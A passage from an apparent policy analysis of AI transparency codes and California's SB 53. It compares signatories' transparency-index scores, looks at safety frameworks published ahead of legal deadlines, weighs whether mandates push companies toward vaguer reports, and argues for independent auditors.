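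Companies that signed the whole code averaged 49 points on the 2025 transparency index, and the rest averaged 31. More open companies may simply have been readier to sign. The nine companies scored in both years allow a rough test of this. The seven that signed the whole code fell from 52 points in 2024 to 49 in 2025, while the two that did not, AI21 Labs and Meta, fell from 68 to 49. Among these nine, then, the signatories were not the more open group beforehand, and their scores fell less. This is only weak evidence that the code helped, because Meta's drop of 29 points accounts for most of the difference, and companies signed too late in 2025 for the code to have affected much of what the index measured.

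The evidence on safety frameworks is a little stronger. Five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Meta's case is the most informative because it had refused to sign the European code, so a general willingness to sign such codes can't explain its improvement. Pressure from a binding law is a better explanation, but the Future of Life Institute was also grading Meta publicly at the time, which may have had some effect.

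There is almost no evidence on how these legal duties have affected the accuracy of developers' reports. Outsiders could not tell an increase in false statements from an increase in truthful ones unless someone examined the underlying records. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that Wiener thought in February it was too soon to judge SB 53, which had then been in force for about a month. It is still too soon to judge the law's effect on accuracy.

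### Minimal reports or no reports

Some critics of mandates expect lawyers to remove detail from reports once every sentence can lead to a penalty. SB 53 gives them grounds for concern, because a precise promise in a framework is easier to break than a vague one, and a detailed account of risk contains more statements that could turn out to be false. The law encourages companies to exceed its minimum but does not reward them for it. Google showed the same caution in Europe when it decided to drop its fact-checking commitments before the disinformation code gained legal force.

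Four of the five companies that published fuller AI frameworks also weakened or dropped promises to pause, as one would expect from this argument. But legal caution can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's clause allowing it to adjust safeguards in response to competitors dates from April 2025, months before SB 53 passed, and Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for rewriting its pledge. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for the Californian and European rules. If only that document counts as its framework under SB 53, the company can make more ambitious promises elsewhere without the same risk of a penalty, but the public can't rely on the law to enforce them.

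System cards have not become shorter, although companies could have met their legal duties with much shorter ones. Customers, researchers and the companies' own marketing still give them reasons to publish more than the law requires.

The argument for mandates is that voluntary reporting can collapse, as it may in the ten-firm example once a few firms stop reporting. A frontier developer that does business in California can't opt out of SB 53 the way Twitter left Europe's disinformation code. Critics can compare even a thin compulsory report with the company's conduct, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's.

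That protection depends on the law staying in force. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 discouraging state regulation of AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A weak national standard could therefore lower the minimum requirements for every company at once.

A minimum reporting requirement also does not make reports truthful. In Responsible Care, the improvement came after outside certification began. California has made companies' promises binding but has not yet settled who will check them. For now, a company runs less legal risk if its framework is vague than if it is candid and precise. Regulators could correct this by specifying what a framework must contain and sending in auditors the company did not choose.
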